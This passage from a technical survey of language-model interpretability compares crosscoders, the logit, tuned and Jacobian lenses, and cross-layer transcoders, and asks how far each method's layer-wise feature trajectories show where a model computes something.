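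These flat profiles contrast with the clear peaks that Lindsey and colleagues found. The difference may arise partly because Demou and colleagues used only eight neighbouring layers from the middle of each network. It may also come from their training method, which enforced sparsity by keeping a fixed average number of features active per token. They didn't penalise decoder norms, so nothing pushed the weak tails of each profile towards zero. If the lack of a penalty explains the difference, the sharpness of a peak depends on a training choice that researchers make before they see any data.

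A model may represent a feature at several layers even when the feature's functional coherence is low, because neighbouring layers contain much of the same information and an encoder needs only one good copy. The digit detector, with a functional coherence of only 1.0, is a likely example. Information about which tokens are digits may well be present throughout these layers, even though the crosscoder reads it from only one. The test blanks out the crosscoder's input without changing the model, so it measures what the dictionary depends on.

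Functional coherence also depends on the dictionary, even when the model stays the same. Demou and colleagues modified the crosscoder so that a feature's weights at different layers come from shared components. During training, they also hid each layer's input at random 5 per cent of the time, so that features relying on a single layer would perform worse. Together, these changes roughly doubled average functional coherence on Pythia-410M, but sharing components alone did not.

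The evidence comes from one training run per combination of model and method. The standard crosscoders were also fairly poor dictionaries. On Pythia-410M, the best single feature for recognising a text's category averaged an F1 score of 47, against 65 for ordinary autoencoders. A better-trained standard crosscoder might draw on more layers.

### Spread and meaning

One result gives some support to the weak claim that a trajectory makes certain functions more likely. In the modified crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, the features with the highest functional coherence respond to words related in meaning, such as verbs of advocacy like "lobbying" and "pleaded" (7.1), negative words like "regret" and "gruesome" (7.0), and US states and cities (6.9). The lowest-scoring features, all at 1.0, respond to digits, code punctuation, closing brackets and fragments of words. Norm coherence was between 5.5 and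 7.4 for every example, so it hardly separated the two groups.

These examples come from the two extremes, and Demou and colleagues didn't report how well functional coherence predicts a feature's type across the whole dictionary. They asked GPT-4o-mini to label features as semantic or surface-level. For Gemma 2 2B, 6 per cent of the clearly classified features were labelled semantic in the standard crosscoder and 44 per cent in the modified one. For Pythia-410M, the share rose from 4 to 13 per cent. They caution that the distinction is subtle and the labelling model isn't always reliable.

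The increase doesn't establish that wider dependence makes features more semantic, because the modified crosscoder differs from the standard one in other ways. The probing results even point in the opposite direction. On Pythia-410M, the version with shared components but no hidden layers had lower functional coherence than the full method, meaning its features depended on fewer layers. Yet those features were better at recognising properties such as a text's topic or language, with an average F1 score of 74 against 68.

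The association, if it holds, is with how many layers a feature depends on, whereas the original inference from BERT was based on where a feature peaks. Broad dependence could give a researcher reason to look for a semantic feature, but it wouldn't show whether that feature resolves word senses or tracks a long passage.

### Do directions drift?

Decoder vectors can also change direction from layer to layer. Lindsey and colleagues show one feature that keeps a fairly stable direction wherever its norm is large, another that turns at about the rate its norm decays, and a third that persists through the whole model while its direction changes rapidly. They conclude that the residual connections don't simply carry these features forward unchanged.

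A smaller experiment suggests how the drift happens. It used a crosscoder trained to read the residual stream just before an MLP block and reconstruct both that stream and the block's output. The features fell into three clear groups: those only in the stream, those only in the block's output, and those in both. For features in both, the stream and output directions were only slightly similar on average, and the similarity varied a lot. The block therefore seems to pass on many features with their meaning unchanged but along a different direction.

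The same experiment gives better evidence of where a feature originates than a peak does. Features present only in the block's output may be ones the block has just computed, and the researchers could trace their inputs. For example, one feature responded to words expressing uniqueness, such as "special" and "exceptional", and each of its inputs responded to a particular such word. Features present only in the stream have not necessarily ended, because the stream keeps them whether or not the block writes them again.

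In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap describe MLP neurons as writing in an approximately fixed set of directions, which seems to conflict with drift. They studied individual neurons, including some in Llama 3.1 8B. Each neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream, as they explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026). For instance, one neuron at layer 28 adds "John" both when the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is the Gospel writer. Shone and Dunlap interpreted the neurons' vectors with the Jacobian lens and tested them by moving neurons' outputs to other layers. A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

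Both findings can be true because the methods measure different things. Moving a neuron's output to a different layer tests how the rest of the network responds to the same vector there. A crosscoder identifies a feature by the texts on which it is active, and the feature's decoder vector at each layer includes everything that reliably accompanies it there. Suppose a model represents a property with a component of size 6 along a direction φ at layer 8, and an MLP block at layer 9 adds a component of size 6 along a perpendicular direction ψ. The best decoder vector then rotates 45 degrees, to halfway between φ and ψ. But the component along φ is still there, and later layers may respond to it as before.

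On this account, much of the drift would come from the model adding related information rather than from a change in what each direction means. This fits Oskin's finding that the middle layers of a small model preserve its coordinates fairly well. It doesn't rule out real rotation, particularly in the early layers, where he found the model moves the input token out of its original direction. Neurons' output vectors may also be more stable than crosscoder features, since they are parts of the model rather than directions a dictionary has learned.

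If the model keeps a feature's original component and adds others, a curve along the original direction still tracks something that later layers can use, though it misses the additions. If the model replaces the original component with a new one, the curve falls even though the information remains. One could test directly which case holds by adding the layer-8 vector of a crosscoder feature with strong drift to the residual stream at layer 12, then comparing the effect with that of adding the feature's layer-12 vector. Similar effects would suggest that the old direction had kept its meaning.

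## Reading each layer as a prediction: the logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses

Researchers have to work out what a crosscoder feature represents from the texts on which it is active. A lens instead uses tokens from the model's vocabulary as labels, so each trajectory follows the score, probability or rank of one token. The three main lenses differ only in how they transform the activation before the model's output matrix scores it, but this difference can move a trajectory's peak by several layers.

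### The logit lens

The oldest lens comes from a 2020 blog post by nostalgebraist, *interpreting GPT*. A logit is a token's score before the model converts scores into probabilities. If N is the model's final normalisation and U its output matrix, the logit lens computes

U·N(h(ℓ))

which is what the model would output if every block after layer ℓ added nothing.

In one of the post's examples, GPT-2 XL was given the abstract of the paper on GPT-3, its much larger successor. After "aut", the top prediction was "oreceptor" in intermediate layers and "oregressive", the correct continuation, in later ones. After "model with 175", the top prediction in intermediate layers was "million" and the final prediction was a comma, though the text had "billion". In general, the earliest layers gave nonsense or shallow guesses, such as words of the right part of speech, and later layers improved on them.

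A token's score is the dot product of its row in U with the normalised stream. A logit-lens curve therefore shows, up to scaling, the relative strength of the stream along a direction that the output matrix fixes in advance. Ranks are more robust to dilution, because if later blocks add vectors that favour no particular token, all the scores shrink together and keep their order.

In another of the post's examples, the text used the phrase "when people say plasma" twice. GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word ranked poorly until the last few layers. This looks like late detection of a repeated passage, the function that Yun and colleagues assigned to some late peaks in BERT. But at the position of the first "plasma", the word kept an unusually good rank through later layers, so the model still had it available to copy. The late rise could mark the layer where attention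 fetched the word, or the layer where the model turned a word it had already fetched towards the output direction.

The logit lens can't separate these cases. As nostalgebraist points out, a model could rotate its vectors arbitrarily at each layer and still compute the same function. The lens would then give nonsense until the end, even though the model had the same information at every depth. Residual connections and weight decay discourage such rotations, which may be why the lens works well on GPT-2.

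The logit lens works much worse on some other models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open model with 32 layers, even with a more forgiving version of the lens that runs the model's last layer before scoring. In two other models, BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top token in more than half the layers was often the input token. A curve for a predicted word would be low in those layers whether or not the model had begun to compute that word.

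The lens also favours some tokens regardless of the text. Belrose and colleagues compared the average probability that the lens gave each token with the average that the model gave it. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, these averages differed by 4 to 5 bits at most layers, so the lens typically gave the tokens that the model predicts only 1/16 to 1/32 of the probability that the model gave them. For comparison, the final predictions of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differed by only 0.0068 bits, although the second model is 75 times larger. A bump in a token's curve therefore needs a baseline, such as the same token's average curve over unrelated text.

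### The tuned lens

The tuned lens corrects for both problems with a matrix A(ℓ) and a constant vector b(ℓ) for each layer:

U·N(A(ℓ)h(ℓ) + b(ℓ))

Belrose and colleagues trained A and b on ordinary text to bring the lens's probabilities close to the model's final probabilities. The vector b approximates what the later layers add on average, and A converts the coordinates of layer ℓ into those of the output. On the GPT-Neo passage, the tuned lens gave interpretable predictions at depths where the logit lens had failed, and its predictions were much less biased.

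The training target also explains why the lens tends to show "Austin" where the model has computed only "Texas". For example, the stream at layer 12 might contain a component for "Texas". In training texts with this component, the model's next token might be "Austin" 20 per cent of the time and "Texas" 5 per cent. The lens can match these outputs by converting the component into a vector that scores "Austin" above "Texas". It will then show "Austin" at layer 12 on a new prompt, even if the model doesn't retrieve the capital until layer 20. An early rise in the answer's score under the tuned lens may therefore mean only that something in the stream correlates with the answer.

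The same target affects what the lens shows in the earliest layers. When the stream contains little information about the next token, the best match to the final probabilities is their average over all text, which favours common tokens like "the" and the comma. Gupta and colleagues (2025) found that the top-ranked tokens in early layers are mostly frequent ones, and interpreted them as initial guesses that later layers refine. But a tuned lens could produce these guesses from its constant b alone, even if the model represents no guess at that depth. Comparing the tuned lens with one that has only b would show how much the activations contribute.

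To test whether the tuned lens relies on the same directions as the model, Belrose and colleagues searched layer 18 of the 24-layer Pythia 410M for the directions whose removal most changed the lens's output. They then removed each direction from the model's own activations. The directions' effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and every direction that mattered to the lens also mattered to the model. In Pythia 160M, they took the lens's ten most influential directions at each layer and replaced the activations' values along them with values from a different text. The resulting changes in the lens's predictions resembled the changes in the model's predictions more closely in later layers. The resemblance was somewhat closer for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer.

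These are good results, but a lens that skips steps could pass both tests. Such a lens could read the "Texas" component as "Austin" because it has learned to associate the two. Removing that component would lower the lens's score for "Austin", and it would also lower the model's score, because the model uses the state to find the capital. Both scores would fall even though the lens had mislabeled the component.

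The choice of lens can reverse a conclusion about depth. Belrose and colleagues measured the layer after which a model's top prediction for an example stops changing, and compared it with how long the model took to learn that example during training. One would expect predictions to settle later for examples that are harder to learn, giving a positive correlation. The correlation was positive on all eleven tasks with the tuned lens, but negative on two of them with the logit lens. On one of those two, recognising duplicate questions, it was 0.59 with the tuned lens and −0.34 with the logit lens.

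*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) replaced the logit lens with tuned lenses in an exploratory check on 100 prompts and found no sign of a significant effect on its results. Both lenses also have a limitation that *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) describes for attention heads. If a head's output favours the answer only after a later MLP block transforms it, the head scores low under both lenses, because neither reproduces the MLP's non-linear transformation.

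### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic researchers published in July 2026, starts from a causal question: if the stream at layer ℓ changed slightly, how would the final layer change? A Jacobian is a matrix that records the answer. Its entry in row i and column j is the change in the final vector's i-th number per unit of change in the earlier vector's j-th number. Because the matrix depends on the text, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, averaged it over 1,000 prompts:

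J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(L, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

Here L is the last layer, t is the position of the change, and t′ is any position from t onwards where an effect could appear. The lens then computes

U·N(J(ℓ)h(ℓ))

The logit lens is the special case in which J(ℓ) leaves every vector unchanged. Including later positions matters because a model may represent a word that it will use several tokens later or never write.

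In one example, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about a crooked painting while working out 3² − 2 without writing it out. They applied the lens in the middle of the word "crookedly". Early readings included "arithmetic" and "math", later ones included "nine", and then "seven". In the final layers the reading was "edly", the next piece of the word the model was copying. A plot for this position would show "nine" peaking before "seven", in the order of the calculation, although neither number appears in the output.

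This is some of the best evidence that the depth of a peak can track a step of processing. Neel Nanda, whom Anthropic invited to review the work, found the results on longer calculations particularly convincing. In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* (2026), he points out that the intermediate results occupy separate bands of layers in the expected order. The researchers found the same bands using directions computed without the lens, from differences between average activations. But this evidence only shows the order of steps within one calculation, such as "nine" peaking before "seven", and not what kind of feature tends to peak at either depth.

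Nanda also explains why the Jacobian lens should be less likely than the tuned lens to skip steps. The tuned lens's trained map learns everything that tends to follow from a concept, including the results of later computation. A Jacobian measures the effect of a tiny change on an arbitrary text, and a tiny change in "Texas" is usually too small to trigger the lookup that produces "Austin".

When a word's score rises under the Jacobian lens, the activation has moved in a direction that, on average, makes the model more likely to output that word now or later. The direction may not have that effect in a particular text. Suppose a step along it raises the score of "basketball" by 3 in one context out of ten and has no effect in the others. The average is 0.3, and the lens applies that 0.3 in all ten. The lens can also miss a direction entirely. If a step raises the score by 1 in half of all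 contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other half, the average is zero, even though the step changes the score in every context.

*MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) found that a word can be readable at a position where the model doesn't use it. They asked the 34-layer Gemma-3-4B-it for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. "Texas" was readable at the word "Dallas" and again at the last position, where it ranked first at layer 25 before "Austin" replaced it. On questions of this kind, edits at the city's name could redirect the answer, but the model did not use the state or country at the last position. A trajectory plotted at the last position would have a clear peak for a representation with no apparent role in the answer.

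*Gathered, Not Admitted* (Mazaheri, 2026) reports a similar gap between what the lens shows and what the model uses in Qwen3.6-27B. Three components changed the lens's reading by amounts within 12 per cent of one another, but their effects on the model's answer differed by a factor of 7.4.

The height of a Jacobian-lens curve also needs careful interpretation. Doubling the size of a network's stream at layer 10 and adjusting the later weights to compensate would leave what the network computes unchanged but halve the Jacobian from that layer. Mazaheri therefore draws no conclusions from the Jacobian's size and takes every reading after the final normalisation, which removes the difference.

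### Where in the network the Jacobian lens works

Gurnee and colleagues number layers from 0 to 100 by percentage of depth. In Sonnet 4.5, the lens gives coherent readings of unspoken concepts from about layer 38 to about layer 92. In earlier layers, its token scores look nearly random. Between layers 38 and 92, the same words tend to stay at the top from one position to the next, as one would expect of a topic or a plan. In later layers, the readings turn into the next output token. Barez and colleagues list this limited range among the method's main weaknesses.

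Because of this range, the trajectory of nearly every unspoken concept under this lens is low for the first third of the network, higher in the middle and low again at the end. A peak in the middle is therefore weak evidence by itself about a particular concept.

The first third of the layers may be quiet because they contain nothing the model could put into words, or because the lens fails there. An experiment without the lens suggests that the model itself changes near layer 38. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the starting vector of a country's name with a blend of two countries' vectors, then measured where the resulting activation lay between those for the two real names. In early layers, its position followed the proportions of the blend. From about layer 38, the activation stayed close to that of one country or the other, and switched between them when the proportions crossed a threshold.

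This is close, in relative depth, to layer 4 of 12 in BERT, where the factor for "left" had become selective for the verb. But a blend of two countries differs from an ambiguous word, and the similarity may be a coincidence.

Zahedi and colleagues found that the Jacobian lens takes more layers to show even the word itself when a real word has several senses. In Gemma, the lens ranked a country's name first or second at the name's own position from layer 1, but the typical rank for words in the antonym and translation tasks was still about 200 at layer 4. Words with more dictionary senses had worse ranks (WordNet lists 24 senses for "flat" and one for "decorative"). The correlation between number of senses and rank was 0.45 for the antonym words and 0.71 for the translation words.

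They attribute this to averaging. A name has a similar effect in every context, but an ambiguous word's effects vary with its sense, so averaging blurs them until the context settles the sense, at around layer 16. Common words also tend to have more senses, so word frequency could explain part of the correlation. If the averaging explanation is right, the layer where an ambiguous word becomes readable is indirect evidence of when the model resolves its sense, which in Gemma is nearly halfway through the network. The same word would peak early in BERT's dictionary curves, since those respond to the word's identity from the start.

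### Different peaks from the same activations

*J-Space* (2026), an article on the AI platform Hugging Face, applies the Jacobian and logit lenses to the base version of the same Gemma model, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". Under the Jacobian lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first from layers 22 to 24, after which words like "legs" and "claws" replace it. Under the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, and "eight" follows at layer 29. A researcher would infer from the Jacobian plot that the model identifies the animal and then represents its anatomy, whereas the logit plot would suggest that both happen together, several layers later.

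Measurements by Zahedi and colleagues suggest how much of such a difference could come from coordinates. For each of 203 words, they compared the logit lens's direction for the word with the Jacobian lens's direction. The average cosine was 0.06 at layer 8, 0.31 at layer 20, 0.51 at layer 27 and 0.79 at layer 33. If a model kept a word at a constant strength of 10 along the Jacobian direction, its component along the logit direction would rise from 0.6 at layer 8 to 7.9 at layer 33. The logit lens would then show a thirteenfold increase caused only by the change in coordinates.

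Real representations need not lie exactly along either direction, and the lenses often differ by less. Zahedi and colleagues found that, across several kinds of question, the Jacobian lens showed the answer only a layer or two before the logit lens.

*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) also found a small difference. It counted prompts on which an Italian model, Minerva-7B, seemed to suppress an answer that a lens could recover from its middle layers. It found 25 such prompts with the Jacobian lens and 21 with the logit lens, which is not a significant difference (p = 0.125). An answer had to rank in the top 10 to count as recovered. On the four prompts where the results differed, the answer ranked 8th or 9th under the Jacobian lens and 17th to 21st under the logit lens, which is a modest difference in rank. In early layers, each lens recovered some answers that the other missed.

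Even with one lens, the peak can depend on how the researcher scores a token's rank. Mazaheri measured how much more readable the language of a passage became in Qwen3.6-27B when the task required the model to use it. On a percentile scale, the difference peaked at layer 26 of 64. On a logarithmic scale, it peaked at layer 41. The vocabulary has about 248,000 tokens, which is why the two scales give such different weight to the same improvement:

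| Improvement in a token's rank | Change in percentile | Change in log₁₀ of rank |
|---|---|---|
| From 50,000th to 25,000th | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| From 25th to 1st | 0.0001 | 1.40 |

The percentile curve mostly shows a word's rise from a very low rank to the top few thousand, while the logarithmic curve mostly shows its final rise to first place. Activation patching placed the transfer of the information near layer 39, which fits the logarithmic peak much better. But the logarithmic peak is no more a property of the model itself than the percentile peak is, and we couldn't have chosen between them without the patching.

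### Corrections to the Jacobian lens

Researchers compute a Jacobian by working backwards from the last layer, and errors can accumulate by the time they reach the early ones. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* describes a correction that changes only this backward pass. It treats the divisor in each normalisation step and the non-linear factor in each MLP neuron as constants, and splits the credit evenly between the two inputs that a gated neuron multiplies. The model's activations stay the same, as *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* notes, so any difference between the J-lens and R-lens readings comes from the lens.

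The R-lens can show a concept many layers earlier than the Jacobian lens. In a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens showed "Japan" at the word "sushi" from layer 2, while the Jacobian lens showed it only from layer 14. In a sentence about the athlete Michael Jordan, "basketball" appeared at layer 4 with the R-lens and layer 20 with the Jacobian lens. At the word "Verona", the R-lens ranked "Italy" first around layer 5, where the Jacobian lens ranked it below 1,000th.

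The R-lens had no advantage on the smallest models, but its lead grew with model size and was largest on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. In nearly all models, removing the R-lens's directions from the activations also reduced accuracy more than removing the Jacobian lens's directions, though this was tested on only 30 questions.

Given these results, the early layers probably do contain readable information. Linear probes, which the developers trained on categories such as famous athletes, usually identified the concept even earlier. The first layer at which a word appears under a lens is therefore an upper limit on when the model starts to represent it. The number of bands that the layers appear to form also depends on the lens. For Qwen3.6-27B, comparing lens directions across layers showed two or three distinct bands with the R-lens and four or five with the Jacobian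 lens.

The J++ lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, presented in October, deals with noise in the average. Some token positions contribute very noisy Jacobians, and the original method counts every position equally. The new version groups the activations at each layer into clusters, eight of them according to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, and computes a separate Jacobian for each:

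J++(ℓ) = w₁J₁(ℓ) + w₂J₂(ℓ) + … + w₈J₈(ℓ)

The weights w come from training and can be negative. In practice, they mostly discard clusters that give poor readings. The J++ lens also uses the R-lens's backward pass and filters out spurious tokens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that it shows the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier version.

This improvement has a drawback for trajectories. The weights and the filter both depend on a standard for what counts as a good reading, which the original average did not use. If that standard favours words that make sense to a researcher, the curves may look more orderly than the model is. A trajectory is more convincing if its peak stays at the same layer under all three versions.

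### The replication on GPT-2

An informal replication on GPT-2 Small and Medium measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token at intermediate layers, over 60 prompts. The Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers of the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. At the remaining layer, its median rank was 220, against 221 for the logit lens. The Jacobian lens also did worse at predicting tokens further ahead, which should have been its strength. Averaging the Jacobian over 150 sequences instead of 30 made almost no difference.

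The experimenter's checks also exposed a weakness in rank as a measure. Since the next token is often a common one, a lens can get a good rank without using any information from the text. In both lenses, each token's score includes the same fixed contribution, which had a correlation of 0.66 with the logarithm of the token's frequency. Subtracting it worsened the logit lens's median rank at the first layer from 43 to 910. In another check, keeping only the largest 1 per cent of the entries in J seemed to improve the Jacobian lens at 7 of the 11 layers, but only nine different tokens came top across the 60 prompts, all of them filler such as commas and spaces.

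The main result is weaker evidence against the Jacobian lens than it seems, because GPT-2 is the model on which the logit lens works best, and the next token is a poor test of a method for finding words that the model doesn't say. Gurnee and colleagues found that their lens almost never matches the next token in the early layers and matches it often only in the last few. According to Nanda, versions of the lens that consider effects at a single position are only slightly better than the logit lens in their quantitative tests, so most of the gain comes from effects on later tokens. The failure on later tokens is harder to dismiss, but the R-lens's lack of an advantage on small models suggests that such corrections may help only in larger ones.

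Nanda and two colleagues tried a larger model, Qwen 3.6 27B, and reproduced the findings on multilingual prompts and misspelled words. They could not reproduce the poetry and arithmetic findings, which they thought might be due to their own errors or the model's weaker abilities. They found only weak evidence of a separate intermediate step on questions that require one, possibly because pairs like "France" and "Paris" are too closely related. The arithmetic result matters most here because the ordered peaks for successive steps come from Anthropic's models, and this attempt did not find them in Qwen.

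### Features without a token

Many features have no lens trajectory because no single token represents them. Nanda's example is the number twenty-two in a model whose vocabulary has a token for each digit but none for the whole number. The vocabulary can also make an unusual feature visible. Qwen has single tokens for Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean", and Nanda and his colleagues found them in Jacobian-lens readings of ambiguous text, including crossword clues and lines of poetry. A model with a mostly English vocabulary might have the same feature without it appearing in the lens readings.

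Grammar is the clearest case of a property that a model uses but that does not show up in a lens's readings. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in which the next word had to be an adjective. When they asked for the next word, the model supplied one, "unacceptable", but neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the readings. When they asked instead for the word's part of speech, related tokens appeared at three positions in the same passage. Verb tense gave the same result. The model must have represented these properties both times, since its predictions were consistent with them, but a trajectory for "adjective" would be flat in the first case and have a peak in the second.

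Such features may well be the majority. Gurnee and colleagues fitted sparse combinations of words to the activations, and these explained at most 10 per cent of the variance beyond what random directions explained. Only a small share of sparse-autoencoder features pointed in directions that the lens can match to words. The rest mainly handled syntax or low-level bookkeeping.

Researchers can also apply a lens to a dictionary feature's own vectors. *Query Lens* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2026) extends the logit lens to read both a feature's encoder, to identify the inputs that activate the feature, and its decoder, to identify the outputs it promotes. It also includes effects that pass through later blocks, which the logit lens ignores. It still describes these inputs and outputs only in words.

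A lens needs a token to show a representation, and this affects the two halves of the original inference differently. A sense of "left" is close to tokens such as "leaving" and "departed", so a lens could in principle follow it from the layer where the model resolves it. For a detector of repeated passages, a lens can show only the word it helps to predict, like the second "plasma", and predictions become readable late. Lens curves would therefore tend to place word senses before long-range patterns even if the model computed both at the same depth.

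## Cross-layer transcoders and the profiles they produce

A cross-layer transcoder describes what the MLP blocks add to the residual stream, whereas a lens or a crosscoder describes what the stream contains at each depth, whichever block put it there. Each transcoder feature reads the stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. It has a decoder norm profile, as a crosscoder feature does, but this profile can fall from layer to layer while the feature's component in the stream is still growing.

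### How the method works

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained cross-layer transcoders on an 18-layer research model and on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Let x(ℓ) be the stream that the MLP block at layer ℓ reads, and y(ℓ) the block's output. The features that read at layer ℓ have activations

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ)·x(ℓ))

where E(ℓ) is a matrix with one encoder vector per feature. JumpReLU sets a value to zero if it is below the feature's threshold and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The transcoder predicts each block's output from the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

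ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ)·a(1) + D(2→ℓ)·a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ)·a(ℓ)

where D(k→ℓ) contains the output vectors for layer ℓ of the features that read at layer k. Training minimises the squared error ‖y(ℓ) − ŷ(ℓ)‖², summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty. A feature with activation a adds

λ · tanh(c·‖d‖·a)

to the penalty. Here d is the feature's output vectors for all layers, joined end to end into one long vector, and λ and c are constants that the researchers choose. The function tanh rises steeply from 0 and then levels off just below 1, so no single feature can cost more than λ on a token. In the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, an average of 88 out of 10 million features were active on a token.

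The main alternative is a set of per-layer transcoders, trained separately for each layer, whose features contribute only to their own layer's MLP output.

Researchers use either kind to build an attribution graph, a diagram of how features lead to the model's output on one prompt. They replace the MLP blocks with the transcoder's features and add the remaining prediction errors back as constants, so that the output is exactly the same as before. They also hold the attention patterns and the divisors in the normalisation steps at the values they had on that prompt. The effect of one feature on another is then linear, and the edge from feature s to a later feature t has the weight

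A(s→t) = a(s) · [sum over ℓ of d(s, ℓ)·J(ℓ→t)·e(t)]

where d(s, ℓ) is the output vector of s for layer ℓ, e(t) is the encoder vector of t, and J(ℓ→t) carries a vector from layer ℓ to the place where t reads, through the residual connections and the fixed attention patterns. The sum runs from the layer where s reads to the last layer before t. The edges into t, including those from tokens and error terms, add up to its value before the threshold. Finally, the researchers prune the graph, which typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and a fifth of the behaviour that the graph explains.

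Each edge combines contributions from several layers, so the graph doesn't show which layers mattered. For example, an edge from a layer-1 feature to a layer-15 feature might come entirely from the layer-1 feature's output vector for layer 14.

### Writing and presence

A transcoder's profile measures how much the MLP blocks write at each layer when the feature is active. The amount present in the stream is the running total of what they have written. For a feature with activation a that reads at layer 1, the total along a direction φ after layer ℓ is

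a · φ·(d(1) + d(2) + … + d(ℓ))

The table gives two hypothetical features in a three-layer model, each with an activation of 1 and output vectors that lie along φ.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A: amount written | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Feature A: norm profile | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Feature A: total in the stream | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Feature B: amount written | 4 | 0 | −4 |
| Feature B: norm profile | 4 | 0 | 4 |
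| Feature B: total in the stream | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Feature A's profile peaks at layer 1 and then declines, but its component in the stream is largest at layer 3. Feature B's profile has a second peak at layer 3, where the model erases the feature. The profile records only the lengths of the output vectors, so it can't distinguish erasure from reinforcement, but comparing the vectors' directions would.

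Even the running total leaves out what the token's starting vector and the attention blocks contributed. Some of this must already be in the stream when the feature becomes active, because its encoder detects the property by reading the stream.

A profile also can't begin before the layer where the encoder reads. If a feature reads at layer 6, its profile is zero at layers 1 to 5, even if the property was readable from layer 2. The starting layer is still useful evidence, much like a linear probe succeeding at that layer. The later part of the profile is weaker evidence, since it shows only what the MLP blocks tend to write after the feature is active.

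Training decisions can affect where a profile begins. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released cross-layer transcoders for the two smallest Gemma 3 models. To save computation, they initialised their multi-layer dictionaries with features from single-layer ones. They worked forward from the earliest layer and skipped later features that closely resembled ones already chosen. When a feature recurs across layers, this procedure favours the earliest copy.

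### Why merge layers at all

The argument for cross-layer features starts with dilution. As the residual stream grows, it dilutes earlier information, so a model has to keep amplifying what later layers need. Per-layer transcoders represent this amplification as a chain of nearly identical features, each activating the next. A cross-layer transcoder can represent it with one feature that has several output vectors.

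Ameisen and colleagues give an example from the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which the model completes with "Denmark". With per-layer transcoders, the graph contained a path of seven features, all for Copenhagen. With the cross-layer transcoder, features at layer 1 replaced the whole chain. Merging such chains also makes a graph more robust, because a single missing feature in a chain can prevent researchers from tracing it any further back.

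For a feature like this one, a broad profile shows that MLP blocks keep writing the feature, which a flat curve of the raw coefficient can't show.

But merging can also hide interactions. In the per-layer graph, the Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two groups then reinforced each other. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this interaction. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if it occurs in the model, the cross-layer account of the mechanism is wrong.

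Other groups have reproduced the practical advantages but found them modest. In *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compared the two kinds of transcoder on GPT-2 by replacement score, the share of the input tokens' influence on the output that passes through features alone and not through error terms. Cross-layer transcoders generally did better, even with about the same number of parameters, but per-layer ones were not dramatically worse. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that the two kinds behaved very similarly when they replaced the MLP blocks in an image model. These comparisons don't show which kind correctly describes the model's internal steps, because different mechanisms can produce the same output.

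### Kinds of feature at different depths

Ameisen and colleagues report that features for particular tokens are common in early layers, more abstract features in middle layers, and features that promote particular output tokens in late layers. Other dictionary studies have found the same broad pattern. Here a feature's layer is the one it reads from, and they give no counts. They also report that some features write mainly to one or a few layers and others write all the way to the last, with most in between. They don't say whether the kind of feature is related to the shape of its profile, and the inference from trajectories would need such a relationship.

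The method is least informative about long-range patterns. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a passage that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The graph has edges from features for the earlier "Sally" to features that promote "Sally" as the next word. It doesn't show why the model attended to the earlier word, because the attention patterns are fixed. A feature's profile may therefore show where MLP blocks write the repeated word, but not where the model detected the repetition.

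### How well the graphs predict interventions

If the transcoder replaces the MLP blocks completely, without error terms, its most likely next token matches the model's in about half of cases. This figure comes from prompts that the 18-layer model completed correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs for 20 prompts by ablating every feature in them and measuring the change in later features. The size of the change had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graph predicted. This is good agreement, but some of it is almost guaranteed, because the direct effect of one feature on another follows from their vectors once the attention patterns are fixed. Only the indirect effects, through features in between, really test the graph.

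They also perturbed the original model and the replacement model in the same way. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Per-layer transcoders had broadly similar cosine similarities. The graphs are therefore most reliable over short distances, and a profile that spans ten or fifteen layers describes effects at distances where the two models agree less.

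### Two steps that look like one

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) presents a case in which the correct mechanism is known. The work came partly out of the autumn 2025 round of SPAR, a mentoring programme. The researchers set the weights of a two-layer network by hand so that it computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is +1 or −1 and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons:

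e = ReLU(a − b − 1)
f = ReLU(b − a − 1)
g = ReLU(c − d − 1)
h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

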